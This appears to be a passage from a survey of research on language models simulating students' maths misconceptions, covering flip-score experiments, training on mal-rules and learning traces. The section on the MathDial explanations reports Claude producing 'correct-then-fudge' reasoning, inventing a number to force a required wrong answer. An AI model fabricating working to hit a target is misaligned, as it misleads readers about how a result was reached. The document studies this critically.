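Ikram and colleagues tried to generate the different routes to a wrong answer automatically. They used 2,220 problems from MathDial, a set of tutoring conversations in which GPT-3.5 played the student. Their method has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 receives a problem and the wrong answer. It writes 12 explanations as a confident seventh-grader who makes one mistake.
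2. A second model rates from 1 to 5 how typical each mistake is of a seventh-grader, and explanations that score below 3 drop out.
3. A third model receives each explanation without its final answer and continues the reasoning. The explanation stays only if this leads to the same wrong answer, a test that the researchers call forward consistency.
4. The second model groups the remaining explanations by misconception and keeps one from each group.

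Forward consistency is close to what BUGGY did when it ran a bug to see whether it reproduced a pupil's answers. But BUGGY could run a bug exactly, whereas a language model has to follow faulty reasoning without correcting it. The researchers compared 11 models on 587 other MathDial solutions and also fine-tuned a small one for the job. These are some of the results when the prompt contained no examples:

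| Model | Reached the student's wrong answer | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 4.6% |

The prompt told the models not to correct any mistakes, but Opus, the most capable model, usually corrected them. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that in conversations, more capable models generally leaked less of what a pupil shouldn't know. The tasks differ, since Xu's models had a written profile of the pupil and the models here had only an unfinished piece of work.

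Of the 26,584 explanations Claude wrote, 67% received the top score for realism, but only 43% passed the forward-consistency test with the fine-tuned Llama. So an explanation can sound realistic without leading to the student's answer. But the Llama model also failed to reach the student's answer on 30% of the original solutions, so the test probably rejected many good explanations. The researchers kept 3,453 explanations for 1,848 problems, and 53% of those problems had at least two explanations.

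Students can reach the same wrong answer in different ways. In one problem, Caitlin has 528 beads, half large and half small, and each bracelet takes 12 large beads and 24 small ones. She can make 11 bracelets, because the 264 small beads run out first. A student who answers 22 may have thought that the large beads run out first and divided 264 by 12. Another may have worked out both 22 and 11 and taken the higher number. A third may have divided all 528 beads by 24.

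A second problem could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose Caitlin has 300 beads of each size, and each bracelet takes 30 large and 10 small. A student who always uses the large beads to work out the answer gets 10, which is right. One who takes the higher number answers 30, and one who divides all the beads by the number of small ones in a bracelet answers 60.

Claude often failed to find a believable mistake and instead forced its working to reach the wrong answer. In the problem about Julia's plastic spoons, it set up the equation x − 3 + 5 = 12 and correctly found that the packet held 10 spoons. It then wrote that she had used 3 of her original spoons, so the packet held 10 − 6 = 4. The 6 appears nowhere in the problem and is there only to produce the 4 that the prompt required. Ikram and colleagues call this "correct-then-fudge". In their realism check, 24% of all the explanations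 received the lowest score, which covers both this kind of explanation and those whose arithmetic or logic breaks down.

Some forced explanations still got through. In one problem, Jason drives for half an hour at 60 miles per hour, and the student must find how fast he has to drive for the last hour to complete a 120-mile trip. One surviving explanation has the student work out the correct speed, 90, but then answer 60 because Jason had already been driving at 60. A real student might do that, but the explanation could just as easily be forced.

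The language models that filtered these explanations never compared them with a real pupil's thinking, and the wrong answers they explain came from GPT-3.5. The collection therefore shows possible causes of a mistake, but not how often each one occurs. A tutor needs those frequencies to choose which cause to check first. The researchers warn against treating the explanations as diagnoses.

### What better evidence would look like

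A better test would show the model some of a student's answers, ask it to state the rule it thinks the student is following, and have it use that rule to predict the student's other answers. This would avoid penalising a model for wording a diagnosis differently from a tutor, and would expose a rule that fits only the first answer. Chen and colleagues use MalruleLib for a test of this kind, in which a model infers a faulty rule from one example and predicts the next wrong answer, sometimes in a differently worded problem. Their students are programs, so the true rule is known, but real students are less consistent.

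The student's working would also help, because it can show where a mistake was made. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on wrong final answers never learned the misconceptions behind them, however much data they had, while models trained on the steps did. They note that school assessments usually record only final answers. Even the working isn't always enough, as with the two pupils who answer 33 to 50 − 23.

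Researchers could supply the missing check by having an interviewer who hadn't seen the model's diagnosis ask a sample of students to solve similar problems aloud, then comparing the interviewer's findings with the diagnosis. Mitton and colleagues' tutoring conversations come closest to this, but the tutors were trying to teach and sometimes moved on before finding the cause. Their study also kept only the cases in which the tutor was at least 75% sure of the misconception, so the test left out the students who were hardest to diagnose.

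A model should also be able to flag answers it can't diagnose. Imran and Bulathwela's later test included the category "needs clarification" for right answers with explanations too short to judge. Gemma put 12% of the hidden misconceptions there, and in most of those cases the human raters hadn't been able to name a specific misconception either. The model then wrote follow-up questions for seven cases, each either a similar problem on which the suspected error would give a wrong answer or a question about the step the student had left out. No student has answered these questions yet.

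## Does a simulated misconception survive feedback?

A tutor who has worked out why a pupil thinks 182 − 125 is 63 still has to change the pupil's mind. Trainee teachers could practise this on a simulated pupil, but only if its answers depend on what they tell it.

To test whether a simulated misconception survives feedback, Do and colleagues had seven language models each play a student who had made a mistake and then heard one of three comments about it.

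### Three comments on the same mistake

The researchers took 1,000 mistakes from MalruleLib's programs and about 1,000 from Eedi's labelled questions. For each mistake, the experiment ran as follows:

1. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote a targeted comment about the student's misconception, in one to three sentences and without giving the answer.
2. The same model wrote the misaligned comment. For the Malrule data, this addressed another misconception from the same area of mathematics. For the Eedi data, it addressed the one behind another wrong option for the same question.
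3. The generic comment was always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"
4. The model playing the student received the problem, the wrong answer and one of the comments. The prompt told it that it was a student who believed the answer was correct, and asked it to respond naturally.
5. GPT-OSS 120B read the reply and recorded whether the student had ended up with the right answer, which the researchers call a flip.

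The Selective Flip Score combines the results:

SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of students who flip after the targeted, misaligned and generic comments. A student who always flipped after the targeted comment and never after the others would score 1. A student who responded to all three in the same way would score 0, whether they always flipped or never did. On the Malrule data, Llama 3.3 70B flipped in 91%, 89% and 73% of cases, so its score is:

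0.91 − ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.91 − 0.81 = 0.10

The other models did no better:

| Model | Flips after targeted comment (Malrule) | After misaligned | After generic | SFS, Malrule | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 95% | 94% | 93% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
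| Qwen3-Next 80B, with reasoning | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Even the two Llama scores overstate how much the content of the comment mattered. The formula can be rewritten as (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G), where the first term is the effect of addressing the right misconception and the second is half the effect of saying something specific instead of "try again". For Llama 3.3 70B the terms are 0.02 and 0.08, so four-fifths of its score comes from the second.

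The researchers also tried prompting the model to consider whether the comment connected with how it had approached the problem. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score with this prompt, 0.14, but only because it flipped less often after the generic comment, 66% of the time instead of 73%. Its flip rates after the other two comments didn't change.

### Why better solvers score lower

When the teacher rejects the answer, most of these models seem to solve the problem again and report the result. Size alone doesn't explain the differences. Qwen3 4B, half the size of the smaller Llama, corrected itself after a bare "try again" 92% of the time, compared with 59% for the Llama.

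Do and colleagues report that more capable models score lower, but they measure capability by F_G, the flip rate after the generic comment. The score subtracts half of F_G, so the formula itself produces some of this correlation. A model that flips 93% of the time after both control comments can't score above 0.07, even if it always flips after the targeted one. The flip rates in the table are better evidence than the correlation.

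When the simulated students changed an answer, they usually gave a sensible explanation rather than a bare "you're right", but the explanation often didn't come from the teacher. In one problem, a student has to solve |x + 1| = −14 and answers 13. The equation has no solution, because an absolute value can't be negative. The targeted comment pointed this out, and the student corrected the answer. The misaligned comment warned only against splitting the expression inside the bars. The student, played by Qwen3-Next with reasoning, replied that it "totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative". The teacher hadn't mentioned this, so the model must have supplied the idea itself.

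To test whether the models would hold on to a mistake better if they first committed to it, the researchers asked the simulated student to explain its wrong answer in one sentence before the teacher commented. GPT-4o mini judged whether the explanation was coherent and matched the intended misconception. The stronger models mostly wrote good explanations but abandoned them after any of the three comments. The extra step made the weakest models less stable, and Qwen3 4B more often moved to a different wrong answer or gave a muddled reply.

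### Did the models have a misconception to lose?

The prompt gave the model a wrong answer but didn't name the misconception behind it. A student who answers 33 to 50 − 23 might never borrow or might think that 0 − N = N, so the answer alone wasn't enough to identify the relevant comment. A low score in this setup doesn't show that the model stopped simulating a misconception, because it may never have simulated one.

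The test with a prior explanation partly answers this objection. Several models worked out the misconception from the answer and stated it in their own words, so they had an explicit misconception to maintain, but they still dropped it. A fuller test would write the misconception into the prompt. Xu and colleagues did this for Raphael, their simulated third-grader, but they didn't compare the three kinds of comment. Nobody seems to have measured the score with the misconception in the prompt and everything else unchanged.

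The comments are a weaker point. GPT-OSS 120B wrote the targeted and misaligned ones, judged the replies, and was one of the seven models tested. The judging probably did little harm, since it is easy to check whether a student ended up with 57. But a misaligned comment can help a student by accident. Suppose the pupil who wrote 63 is told about a different error, forgetting to reduce the tens digit after borrowing. That comment still reveals that the problem needs borrowing, and a pupil who had learned to borrow but forgot to do it might well correct the answer. So a high flip rate after misaligned comments is not always a fault.

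The generic comment contains no such clue, so it is the cleanest part of the experiment. After receiving it, five of the seven models corrected themselves at least 92% of the time on the Malrule data and at least 94% on Eedi. This is hard to reconcile with a student who has a misconception, unless real pupils also recover that often when a teacher only asks them to try again.

### How real learners respond

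Do and colleagues don't compare their simulated students with real ones. Some real wrong answers are slips, so even a perfect simulation of a class should score below 1. Suppose 100 pupils answer 63 to 182 − 125. Thirty slipped and correct themselves after any comment. The other 70 never borrow, and 42 of them correct themselves only after the targeted comment. The share who correct themselves is then 0.72 after the targeted comment (F_T) and 0.30 after each of the other two (F_M and F_G), so the score is 0.42. These numbers are invented because no study seems to have given real pupils all three comments.

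The closest data come from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025), which reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When a pupil chose a wrong option on the first question of a unit, the platform gave either a written hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor, then showed the same question again. Pupils answered correctly on 65.4% of second attempts after the hint, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor, and 93.0% after a chat with LearnLM, a Google language model whose messages human tutors checked before sending.

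A pupil guessing among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time. If everyone who didn't follow the hint guessed at random, only about 48% of pupils followed it, since 0.48 + 0.52 × ⅓ is about 0.65. On Eedi questions, six of the seven simulated students corrected themselves after 90% to 98% of targeted comments, so they seem far easier to teach by a written comment than these pupils were. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, corrected itself after 66% of targeted comments, close to the pupils' rate, but it also did so after 51% of generic comments, which suggests that it was often just failing to solve the problem.

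The trial had no generic or misaligned hint, so it can't show how selective the pupils were. Eedi could test this by adding two groups to the same design, one that sees only "try again" and one that sees the hint written for a different wrong option.

One experiment suggests that a comment about the learner's own mistake may matter less than is assumed in the score. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for the fencing around a field. None could do this at the start. After each practice problem, one group saw only the right equation and a second also saw a standard explanation of it. A third group saw the standard explanation and, after a mistake, two or three sentences from a language model about that mistake. The fourth group chatted with a language model that asked guiding questions.

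The personal explanations produced no detectable gain over the standard one on a later test, and neither reliably helped more than the right equation alone. This test didn't measure selective flips directly, because it used new problems and the standard explanation showed how to reach the answer. Students also got the personal explanation in addition to the standard one, so it may have added little. Still, these novices didn't respond much more to a comment about their own error than to the standard explanation, which gives some reason to doubt that a realistic student would score close to 1.

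In the fourth group's conversations, real learners could be slow to change their minds. The tutor guided learners to the right equation after 131 of 206 errors (64%) and otherwise gave them the answer after six replies. One learner had to write an equation for 500 feet of fence around a rectangular yard, with a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length x. The learner began with x + 2y = 500. Asked about a yard with no gate, the learner correctly wrote 2x + 2y = 500, but returned to x + 2y = 500 when the tutor brought the gate back, explaining that the side with the gate didn't need a fence. The learner wrote 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 only after the tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side. This learner defended the wrong idea until a question addressed it directly, much as a high-scoring simulated student would.

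Real students may also accept comments that are wrong. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), physics students rated the correctness of feedback that a language model had written on their solutions. On the problem with the most ratings, nine students who received incorrect feedback gave it an average of 4.0, and 27 who received correct feedback gave it 4.3. The difference wasn't statistically significant, though nine ratings are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Across all six problems, only two students wrote comments pointing out errors in the feedback. These results suggest that students often can't tell when feedback is wrong, but they don't show whether anyone changed an answer because of it.

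### Training a model to keep its mistake

Do and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, to respond selectively. They had GPT-4o mini write three example replies to each comment. In these replies, the student corrected the answer after the targeted comment, but defended the mistake, kept it without much thought, or became confused after the other two. GPT-4o mini then checked the replies and discarded those that didn't fit.

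Fine-tuning on these examples increased the scores of both models, compared with the prompt about relevance:

| Model | Gain on Malrule | Gain on Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +0.555 | +0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.447 | +0.090 |

Fine-tuning made the models flip much less often after misaligned and generic comments, and only slightly less often after targeted ones. Training them further on pairs of good and bad replies changed little. Reinforcement learning, which gives a model points for its own replies, helped more consistently. The model gained 1 point for correcting the answer after a targeted comment and lost 1 point for failing to. After the other comments, it lost half a point for correcting the answer and gained half a point for keeping it. If the three types of comment are equally common, the average number of points is two-thirds of the Selective Flip Score, so raising the average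 also raises the score. In three of the four combinations of model and data, reinforcement learning produced more flips after targeted comments without adding any after misaligned ones.

Some of the gain may come from a shortcut. The generic comment is always the same two sentences, so a model can learn to keep its answer whenever they appear, without modeling what the student believes. To tell a targeted comment from a misaligned one, the model has to judge whether the comment fits the wrong answer, which is closer to what the score is meant to measure. The smaller gains on Eedi, where the misconceptions are more alike, suggest that this judgment is harder to learn. But models trained on one data set also improved substantially on the other, so they learned more than specific misconceptions.

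The training also assumes that a student should never recover after "try again", which could make simulated students too stubborn. In *AdaTutor*, Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi (2026) responded to the low flip scores by having their simulated students keep a separate record of what they know. This record does not change after praise, a request to try again, an irrelevant comment or a message that only reveals the answer. Before any tutoring, these students solved 4.3% of the school word problems in GSM8K. After up to five short hints they solved 8.4%, while worked examples raised the figure to 66.4%. Each hint was a single question that named no method, so real pupils might not have learned much from it either. Without data on real pupils, we can't tell whether 8.4% is realistic.

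*StudentSim* measures "guidance responsiveness", the share of wrong answers that a simulated student corrects after a tutor's guidance. It doesn't test misaligned or generic comments for comparison. In mathematics, the trained simulators scored 92%, and GPT-5.4, prompted to play the student, scored 71%. A model that solved every problem again would score 100% on this measure and 0 on the Selective Flip Score. The measure also doesn't compare the simulators with real pupils, because a language model wrote the mathematics guidance and the target was the right answer from an answer key, not what the student went on to write. In the chess part of the study, a program that couldn't read the guidance still made the "corrected" move 27% of the time, which shows why such a measure needs a control.

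### Predicting what real pupils say next

A simulation can also be compared with real pupils one reply at a time. Scarlatos and colleagues used 1,911 online conversations between Eedi's tutors and British pupils, each about one multiple-choice mathematics question. They gave a model the real conversation up to some point, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared this with what the pupil had written. Seven measures covered:

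- the type of reply, such as answering, asking a question or just acknowledging the tutor
- whether the reply was right or wrong
- when the real pupil was wrong, whether the simulated one made the same error
- how much the reply changed a knowledge tracing model's estimates of the pupil's skills
- similarity of meaning
- overlap in wording
- how likely the tutor's real next message would be after the simulated reply

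They prompted OpenAI's models in several ways and fine-tuned two small Llama models on the real conversations. They then trained the fine-tuned models further to prefer replies that did well on the measures. This table shows three of the seven:

| Method | Same type of reply | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, with a personality profile | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% |
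| GPT-4.1, with a similar conversation as an example | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the real conversation | 51.0% | 67.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with further training | 67.6% | 57.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with further training | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

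With ordinary prompts, the models almost never made the pupil's error. The percentages are consistent with 908 wrong pupil replies, of which GPT-5 mini matched about 8 and the best fine-tuned model about 74. The fine-tuned models clearly resembled real pupils more in most other ways. The prompted models did slightly better on correctness, mostly because they nearly always answered correctly, and correct answers are also real pupils' most common kind of reply.

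In one conversation, a pupil had to find the number that gives 1/6 when multiplied by 5/8. The pupil suggested using the inverse, and the tutor asked what that would be. The real pupil proposed dividing 5/8 by 1/6, which is the wrong way round. GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt correctly divided 1/6 by 5/8. GPT-5 mini solved the whole problem, giving the answer 4/15. After further training, the larger Llama wrote the same wrong division as the pupil.

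The summary row is an upper limit for prompting, because GPT-4.1 had read the whole conversation in advance and written a description of the pupil, including the mistakes. In a conversation about putting numbers in order, for example, the summary included the fact that the pupil first picked −5 as the largest number in a list containing 7. Even with this information, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one in five errors. The summary may not have made clear when each mistake would happen, but it gave the model far more information than any tutoring system could have beforehand.

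This test differs from the flip experiment because a pupil's mid-conversation error can be a new one, on a small question the tutor has just asked. A model can therefore miss it without having abandoned any misconception. Scarlatos and colleagues point out that nobody knows how high a perfect simulator could score. The models also had no record of the pupil's earlier work, which would have helped them anticipate repeated mistakes.

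Language models labelled the real replies and judged whether the errors matched, so the researchers had three people who had taught or tutored mathematics check a sample of 190 replies. The raters judged that the further-trained Llama 8B made the real pupil's error 6% of the time, GPT-4.1 with the simple prompt 4% and GPT-4.1 with the summary 24%. These percentages are consistent with 3, 2 and 12 matches out of only 49 wrong replies, so the gap between the first two means little. But the raters agreed well with the automatic measures, and they found the Llama's replies closest to the pupils' in type and wording.

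The fine-tuned models also came closer to the length of real replies. Pupils wrote 4.1 words on average, and 62% of their replies had three words or fewer. GPT-4.1, given an example conversation, averaged 10.9 words, and the further-trained Llama 8B averaged 2.3. When a tutor asked whether one pupil was ready to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." Some real pupils are chatty and others seem helpless throughout, but the fine-tuned models sounded much the same from one pupil to the next, so they don't give a teacher practice with different kinds of pupils.

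### What teachers noticed

Teachers who have tutored simulated students describe some of the same problems. For *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers and tutors who had helped create MathDial by tutoring GPT-3.5 as it played a sixth-grader. The model had first written a wrong solution and then acted as a student who believed it, much like the students in the flip experiment.

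The teachers said that the simulated students sometimes agreed too readily and changed their whole approach. One said that a human student wouldn't "immediately abandon a solution they've come up with". The simulated students' knowledge could also jump ahead instead of building gradually. In other conversations, the same simulator could get stuck and repeat one solution over and over. Teachers complained about this in 51 of the 377 written comments they left on their conversations. Most teachers recognised the repetition from real classrooms, and Martynova and colleagues advise developers to keep it.

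The simulated students' feelings seemed the least realistic part. Eight of the 12 teachers had real students who go quiet or give up when they don't know what to do, but the simulated ones always tried again. They also talked too much, writing 68% of the words in their conversations, while real students wrote 12% to 34% in the human conversations the researchers used for comparison. By contrast, one tutor in the LearnLM trial described a pupil who had reached the answer and responded to a further question with "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

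The two studies disagree about whether simulated students ask fewer questions than real ones. The teachers felt the simulations lacked students who asked questions, while Scarlatos and colleagues found that prompted models asked for information far more often than Eedi's pupils did. The models and prompts differed, and the teachers may have been comparing the simulations with classroom discussion, where pupils probably ask more than they do in a short chat about one question.

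Despite these complaints, teachers rated 79% of the MathDial conversations as typical of a sixth-grader. The ratings may reflect how well the lesson went more than how realistic the student was. In the conversations rated typical, 83% of the students overcame their confusion, compared with 43% in the rest, which were also longer. A lesson goes smoothly when the simulated student gives up a mistake easily, so a high rating doesn't rule out the fault that the Selective Flip Score measures.

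A newer model than GPT-3.5 might sound more natural, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at simulating a pupil. Martynova and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, told to act as a one-year-old, answered more logic questions correctly than GPT-3.5 did.

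## Giving a language model a stable student state

Telling a language model to act as a one-year-old doesn't remove what it knows. Researchers have tried two ways of making a simulated student's knowledge more stable. One is to train the student's mistakes into the model's weights. Do and colleagues, for example, trained small models to give up a mistake only after a relevant comment. The other is to keep a record of the student outside the model, so that a separate program determines what the student gets right or wrong and the language model only writes the student's replies.

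Training requires many examples of wrong reasoning, which are scarce. Researchers have obtained them by having language models invent mistakes, by generating mistakes from hand-written mal-rules, and by using real students' work.

### MISTAKE: learning from invented errors

Ross and Andreas train two models together. The simulation model receives a question and a description of a misconception, and works its way to the wrong answer that such a student would give. The inference model does the reverse, starting from a wrong answer and describing the misconception behind it. Both start as Llama 3.1 8B. The training data contains no real students' mistakes, although the prompts include a few worked examples. Each round goes as follows:

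1. The original Llama model receives a question with its right answer and writes three wrong answers. Together they form a multiple-choice question.
2. For each wrong answer, the inference model describes a misconception that could have produced it.
3. The simulation model receives the question and that description, and chooses the answer that the student would give.
4. A program compares the two answers. If the simulated answer matches the wrong answer from step 1, the example counts double in training. A different wrong answer counts once, and the program drops any example where the simulated student got the question right.
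5. Both models train on these examples, then carry out steps 2 and 3 in the next round.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The right answer is 17 − (−10) = 27, and the three wrong answers are 2, 12 and 17. For 17, the inference model's explanation is that the student takes the largest number to be the range. A student who believes this would answer 17, so the example passes the check and gets double weight. For 2, the explanation is only that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest, which is true of almost any wrong answer. The simulation model predicts that the student subtracts the last number from the first, 2 − (−10), and answers 12. The example stays in the data at the normal weight because 12 is still a plausible mistake. Dropping all such mismatches made the results slightly worse.

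The check shows that a misconception fits an answer, but not that any student has ever had the misconception. A star-bug, a procedure that no pupil would use, could pass it. The check is also fairly easy to pass by luck, because the simulation model chooses from the listed options and would match a third of the time if it picked one of the three wrong answers at random.

Ross and Andreas ran four rounds on Eedi's questions and tested the models against the experts' labels:

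| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | After MISTAKE | GPT-4.1, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong answer that fits a stated misconception | 40.8% | 44.4% | 66.3% |
| Finding the misconception behind a wrong answer (MAP@25) | 0.178 | 0.204 | 0.271 |
| Share of invented distractors that match an expert's | 22.6% | 37.1% | 44.7% |

The paper reports these gains as 9%, 15% and 64.6% relative to the starting scores. On the first task, the model gained 3.6 percentage points, and picking a wrong option at random would score 33%. Training only one of the two models helped less. One test question asks for a common multiple of 4, 6 and 12, and the model has to predict the answer of a student who finds a multiple of one number but not a common multiple. The trained model chose 12, the right answer to the question, but the student's labeled answer was 20.

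The gain on distractors is larger and requires no retraining. When Ross and Andreas applied the same check to GPT-4.1's distractors, the share that matched an expert's rose from 44.7% to 49.0%. But this score counts only the distractors that pass the check, so it doesn't show how many of the experts' distractors the method misses. MISTAKE looks more useful for writing test questions than for simulating a student.

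### When one misconception spreads

Hand-written rules give more control, because the researcher knows exactly which error each example contains. In their algebra study, Sonkar and colleagues used a program that solves 15 types of linear equation, with or without one of 20 misconceptions. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to solve at least 90% of the equations correctly, then trained copies of it on 100 to 3,200 examples of one misconception.

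One of the misconceptions is to add the number outside a bracket instead of multiplying by it, so that 3(x + 2) becomes 3 + (x + 2). After 800 examples, the model made this error on about 90% of the equations where it applies. A faithful simulated student should stop solving those equations correctly, and the model did. But it also got worse at equations where the error doesn't apply, solving only 64% of them correctly after 100 examples and 20% after 3,200.

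This happened because every new example contained the error and none showed where to stop making it. Sonkar and colleagues added correct solutions to the training data, and one correct example for every four with the error was often enough. For the bracket error, the model's overall accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 23% to 87%, and it still made the error in more than 90% of the cases where it should have.

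Those last two figures are hard to reconcile in a single student. The bracket error applies to four of the 15 equation types, so a model that always made it there could solve at most 11/15 of the problems, or 73%. Unless the paper has mislabelled the 87%, the model must be solving some equations both correctly and with the error, presumably depending on what the prompt asks for. That would be useful in a tutor, but a pupil who can't multiply out brackets couldn't do it.

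Some misconceptions were much harder to train than others. After 100 examples, the model learned to ignore the 3 in 3x = 12 and answer 12. Another misconception turns 3(2 × 5) into 3 × 2 × 3 × 5, which gives 90 instead of 30. Even after 3,200 examples, the model made this error only 9% of the time, and its accuracy at solving problems correctly had fallen from 80% to 19%.

### Ten misconceptions at once

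Liu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with Llama, Phi and Qwen models of four to eight billion parameters. Training on one misconception again made the models worse at solving equations correctly, and 200 to 400 correct examples again repaired most of the damage on equations where the error didn't apply.

They then trained each model on ten misconceptions together, as a tutor with many pupils might need. They expected this to harm correct solving more, but with 100 to 800 examples of each misconception, the models learned the errors and their accuracy at solving problems correctly rose from 93% to 98%, even though the training data included no correct examples. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model tell right reasoning from wrong.

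The instructions may matter too. Four of the ten misconceptions concern the last step of solving an equation such as 3x = 12, where the right answer is 4. A pupil might add the numbers and get 15, subtract 12 from 3 and get −9, ignore the 3 and get 12, or divide 3 by 12 and get ¼. A model can reproduce all four only if the prompt indicates which error to make, so training on the mixture teaches it to link each error to an instruction, which training on a single misconception doesn't require.

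This makes the ten-misconception model a promising tool for a tutor that already knows which misconception a pupil has, but it needs more data than a class can supply. With 80 examples of each misconception, only one of the ten reached 90%. A typical class has 20 to 30 pupils, and rare misconceptions may hardly appear even in a whole school, so Liu and colleagues expect schools would have to pool their records.

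The records would also need to include the steps students took, because models trained only on wrong final answers reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. For three of the misconceptions, all involving brackets, the rate stayed below 1%.

Suppose a pupil solves 7x = 2(3x + 4) by multiplying only the first term in the bracket by 2. The working shows 7x = 6x + 4, so the mistake is easy to see. The final answer, x = 4 instead of 8, could also come from an arithmetic slip or from copying the 4. The models may also have struggled partly because they had to answer without writing any steps, which is hard for a language model even when it is trying to get the right answer. Training on correct final answers alone would show how much this matters.

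### The student data paradox

The first warning that student errors could damage a model came from dialogues. Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024), in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, trained Vicuna, an open chatbot, on 648 conversations between tutors and students about college biology. One version learned to write the student's turns and another the tutor's. These are the scores for the model with seven billion parameters:

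| Test | Original | Tutor's turns | Student's turns | Student's turns, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 53.2% | 52.1% | 40.6% | 45.5% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs) | 50.3% | 52.3% | 36.9% | 44.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 51.0% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 51.5% |

Learning the student's part of the conversations lowered the first two scores by about 13 percentage points, but learning the tutor's part did not cause a similar drop. The paradox in the title is that the data meant to help a tutor understand its students makes it a less reliable source of facts.

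The MMLU scores hardly moved, which complicates the claim that the model lost knowledge. The model may have kept most of its facts but become readier to give the wrong answer that a student might give. The researchers put a marker at the beginning and end of every student turn in the training data, so that the model could learn to connect student-like answers with the markers. This recovered 39% of the loss on ARC and 59% of the loss on TruthfulQA. The recovery also suggests that the model kept most of its facts, since the markers could hardly have restored facts that training had erased.

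The researchers also argue that training one model as the tutor and another as the student isn't enough, because students contradict one another. One solves Ax = B as x = B − A and another as x = B + A. If a model can't hold contradictory rules at the same time, each consistent set of misconceptions would need its own model. The researchers present this as a theorem, but it depends on that assumption, and they acknowledge that a single model could work if the assumption is wrong. Liu and colleagues' later experiment is evidence against the assumption, since one model learned four contradictory ways of finishing the same equation and still solved it correctly when asked.

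Another way to protect the original model is to leave it unchanged and mix its output with a second model's. In *PS²* (2026), An and colleagues simulate students at different levels, without any student data, by blending the scores that a strong model and a weak one give to each possible next word. The weak model has been fine-tuned to make conceptual and procedural errors. Changing the blend moves the simulated student smoothly between weak and strong. This controls how often the student goes wrong, but doesn't by itself make the student hold one particular misconception.

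### What real learning histories add

A finished piece of work leaves out most of what the student did to produce it. A student coding a snowman might draw one circle, stack the others in the wrong place, look up how coordinates work, and then add colours. For *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) collected such histories from Pencil Code, a free website where beginners learn to program. Each trace lists, in order and with times, every version of a program that a student ran. The data cover nine years and more than a million students.

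To find out what the histories contribute, the researchers trained small language models on full traces, on final programs only, or on artificial traces that build up the final program by adding lines. They also gave each student a list of 768 numbers. The model takes these numbers as input before the program, and training adjusts them. They work as a compact student model, though nobody chose what each number represents.

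The model trained on real traces imitated both how students work and what they hand in. Its programs moved away from the finished version and back again more often for students who had done so themselves. A model trained on the artificial traces can't learn this, because those traces only add lines. The 768 numbers also held more information about a student's habits, such as how often they backtrack, when they came from real traces rather than final programs.

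A new student's state starts as random numbers, and the researchers updated only these, keeping the rest of the model fixed. Updating them on one trace made the predictions more like the student's real work, and the improvement levelled off after about four traces. Needing so few traces would suit a classroom, but the test covered only students with 20 to 200 traces, and the average user left fewer than three.

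The histories also helped with repairing programs. The researchers had each model continue student programs that had failed to run, for instance because "babyblue" wasn't a colour the system supported. The model trained on real traces ended with a working program 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 39% to 45% for the one trained on artificial traces. Training on more elaborate artificial traces, in which lines could be deleted as well as added, gave a success rate of about 40%. The researchers think this fell short because the artificial traces treated every line alike, while real students get some parts of a program wrong much more often than others.

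This result shows that the model can continue from a mistake. But a faithful student model should fail as often as the student would, and the paper doesn't compare the 60% with how often those students fixed their programs. Replacing a student's numbers with those of a strong student produced more working programs, but those programs looked less like what the student wrote.

The model also depends heavily on having seen the assignment before. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, a larger version scored 0.28 on known assignments for both known and new students, but 0.06 for known students on new assignments. It has learned much more about how beginners approach the snowman assignment than about how a particular beginner would approach a different one.

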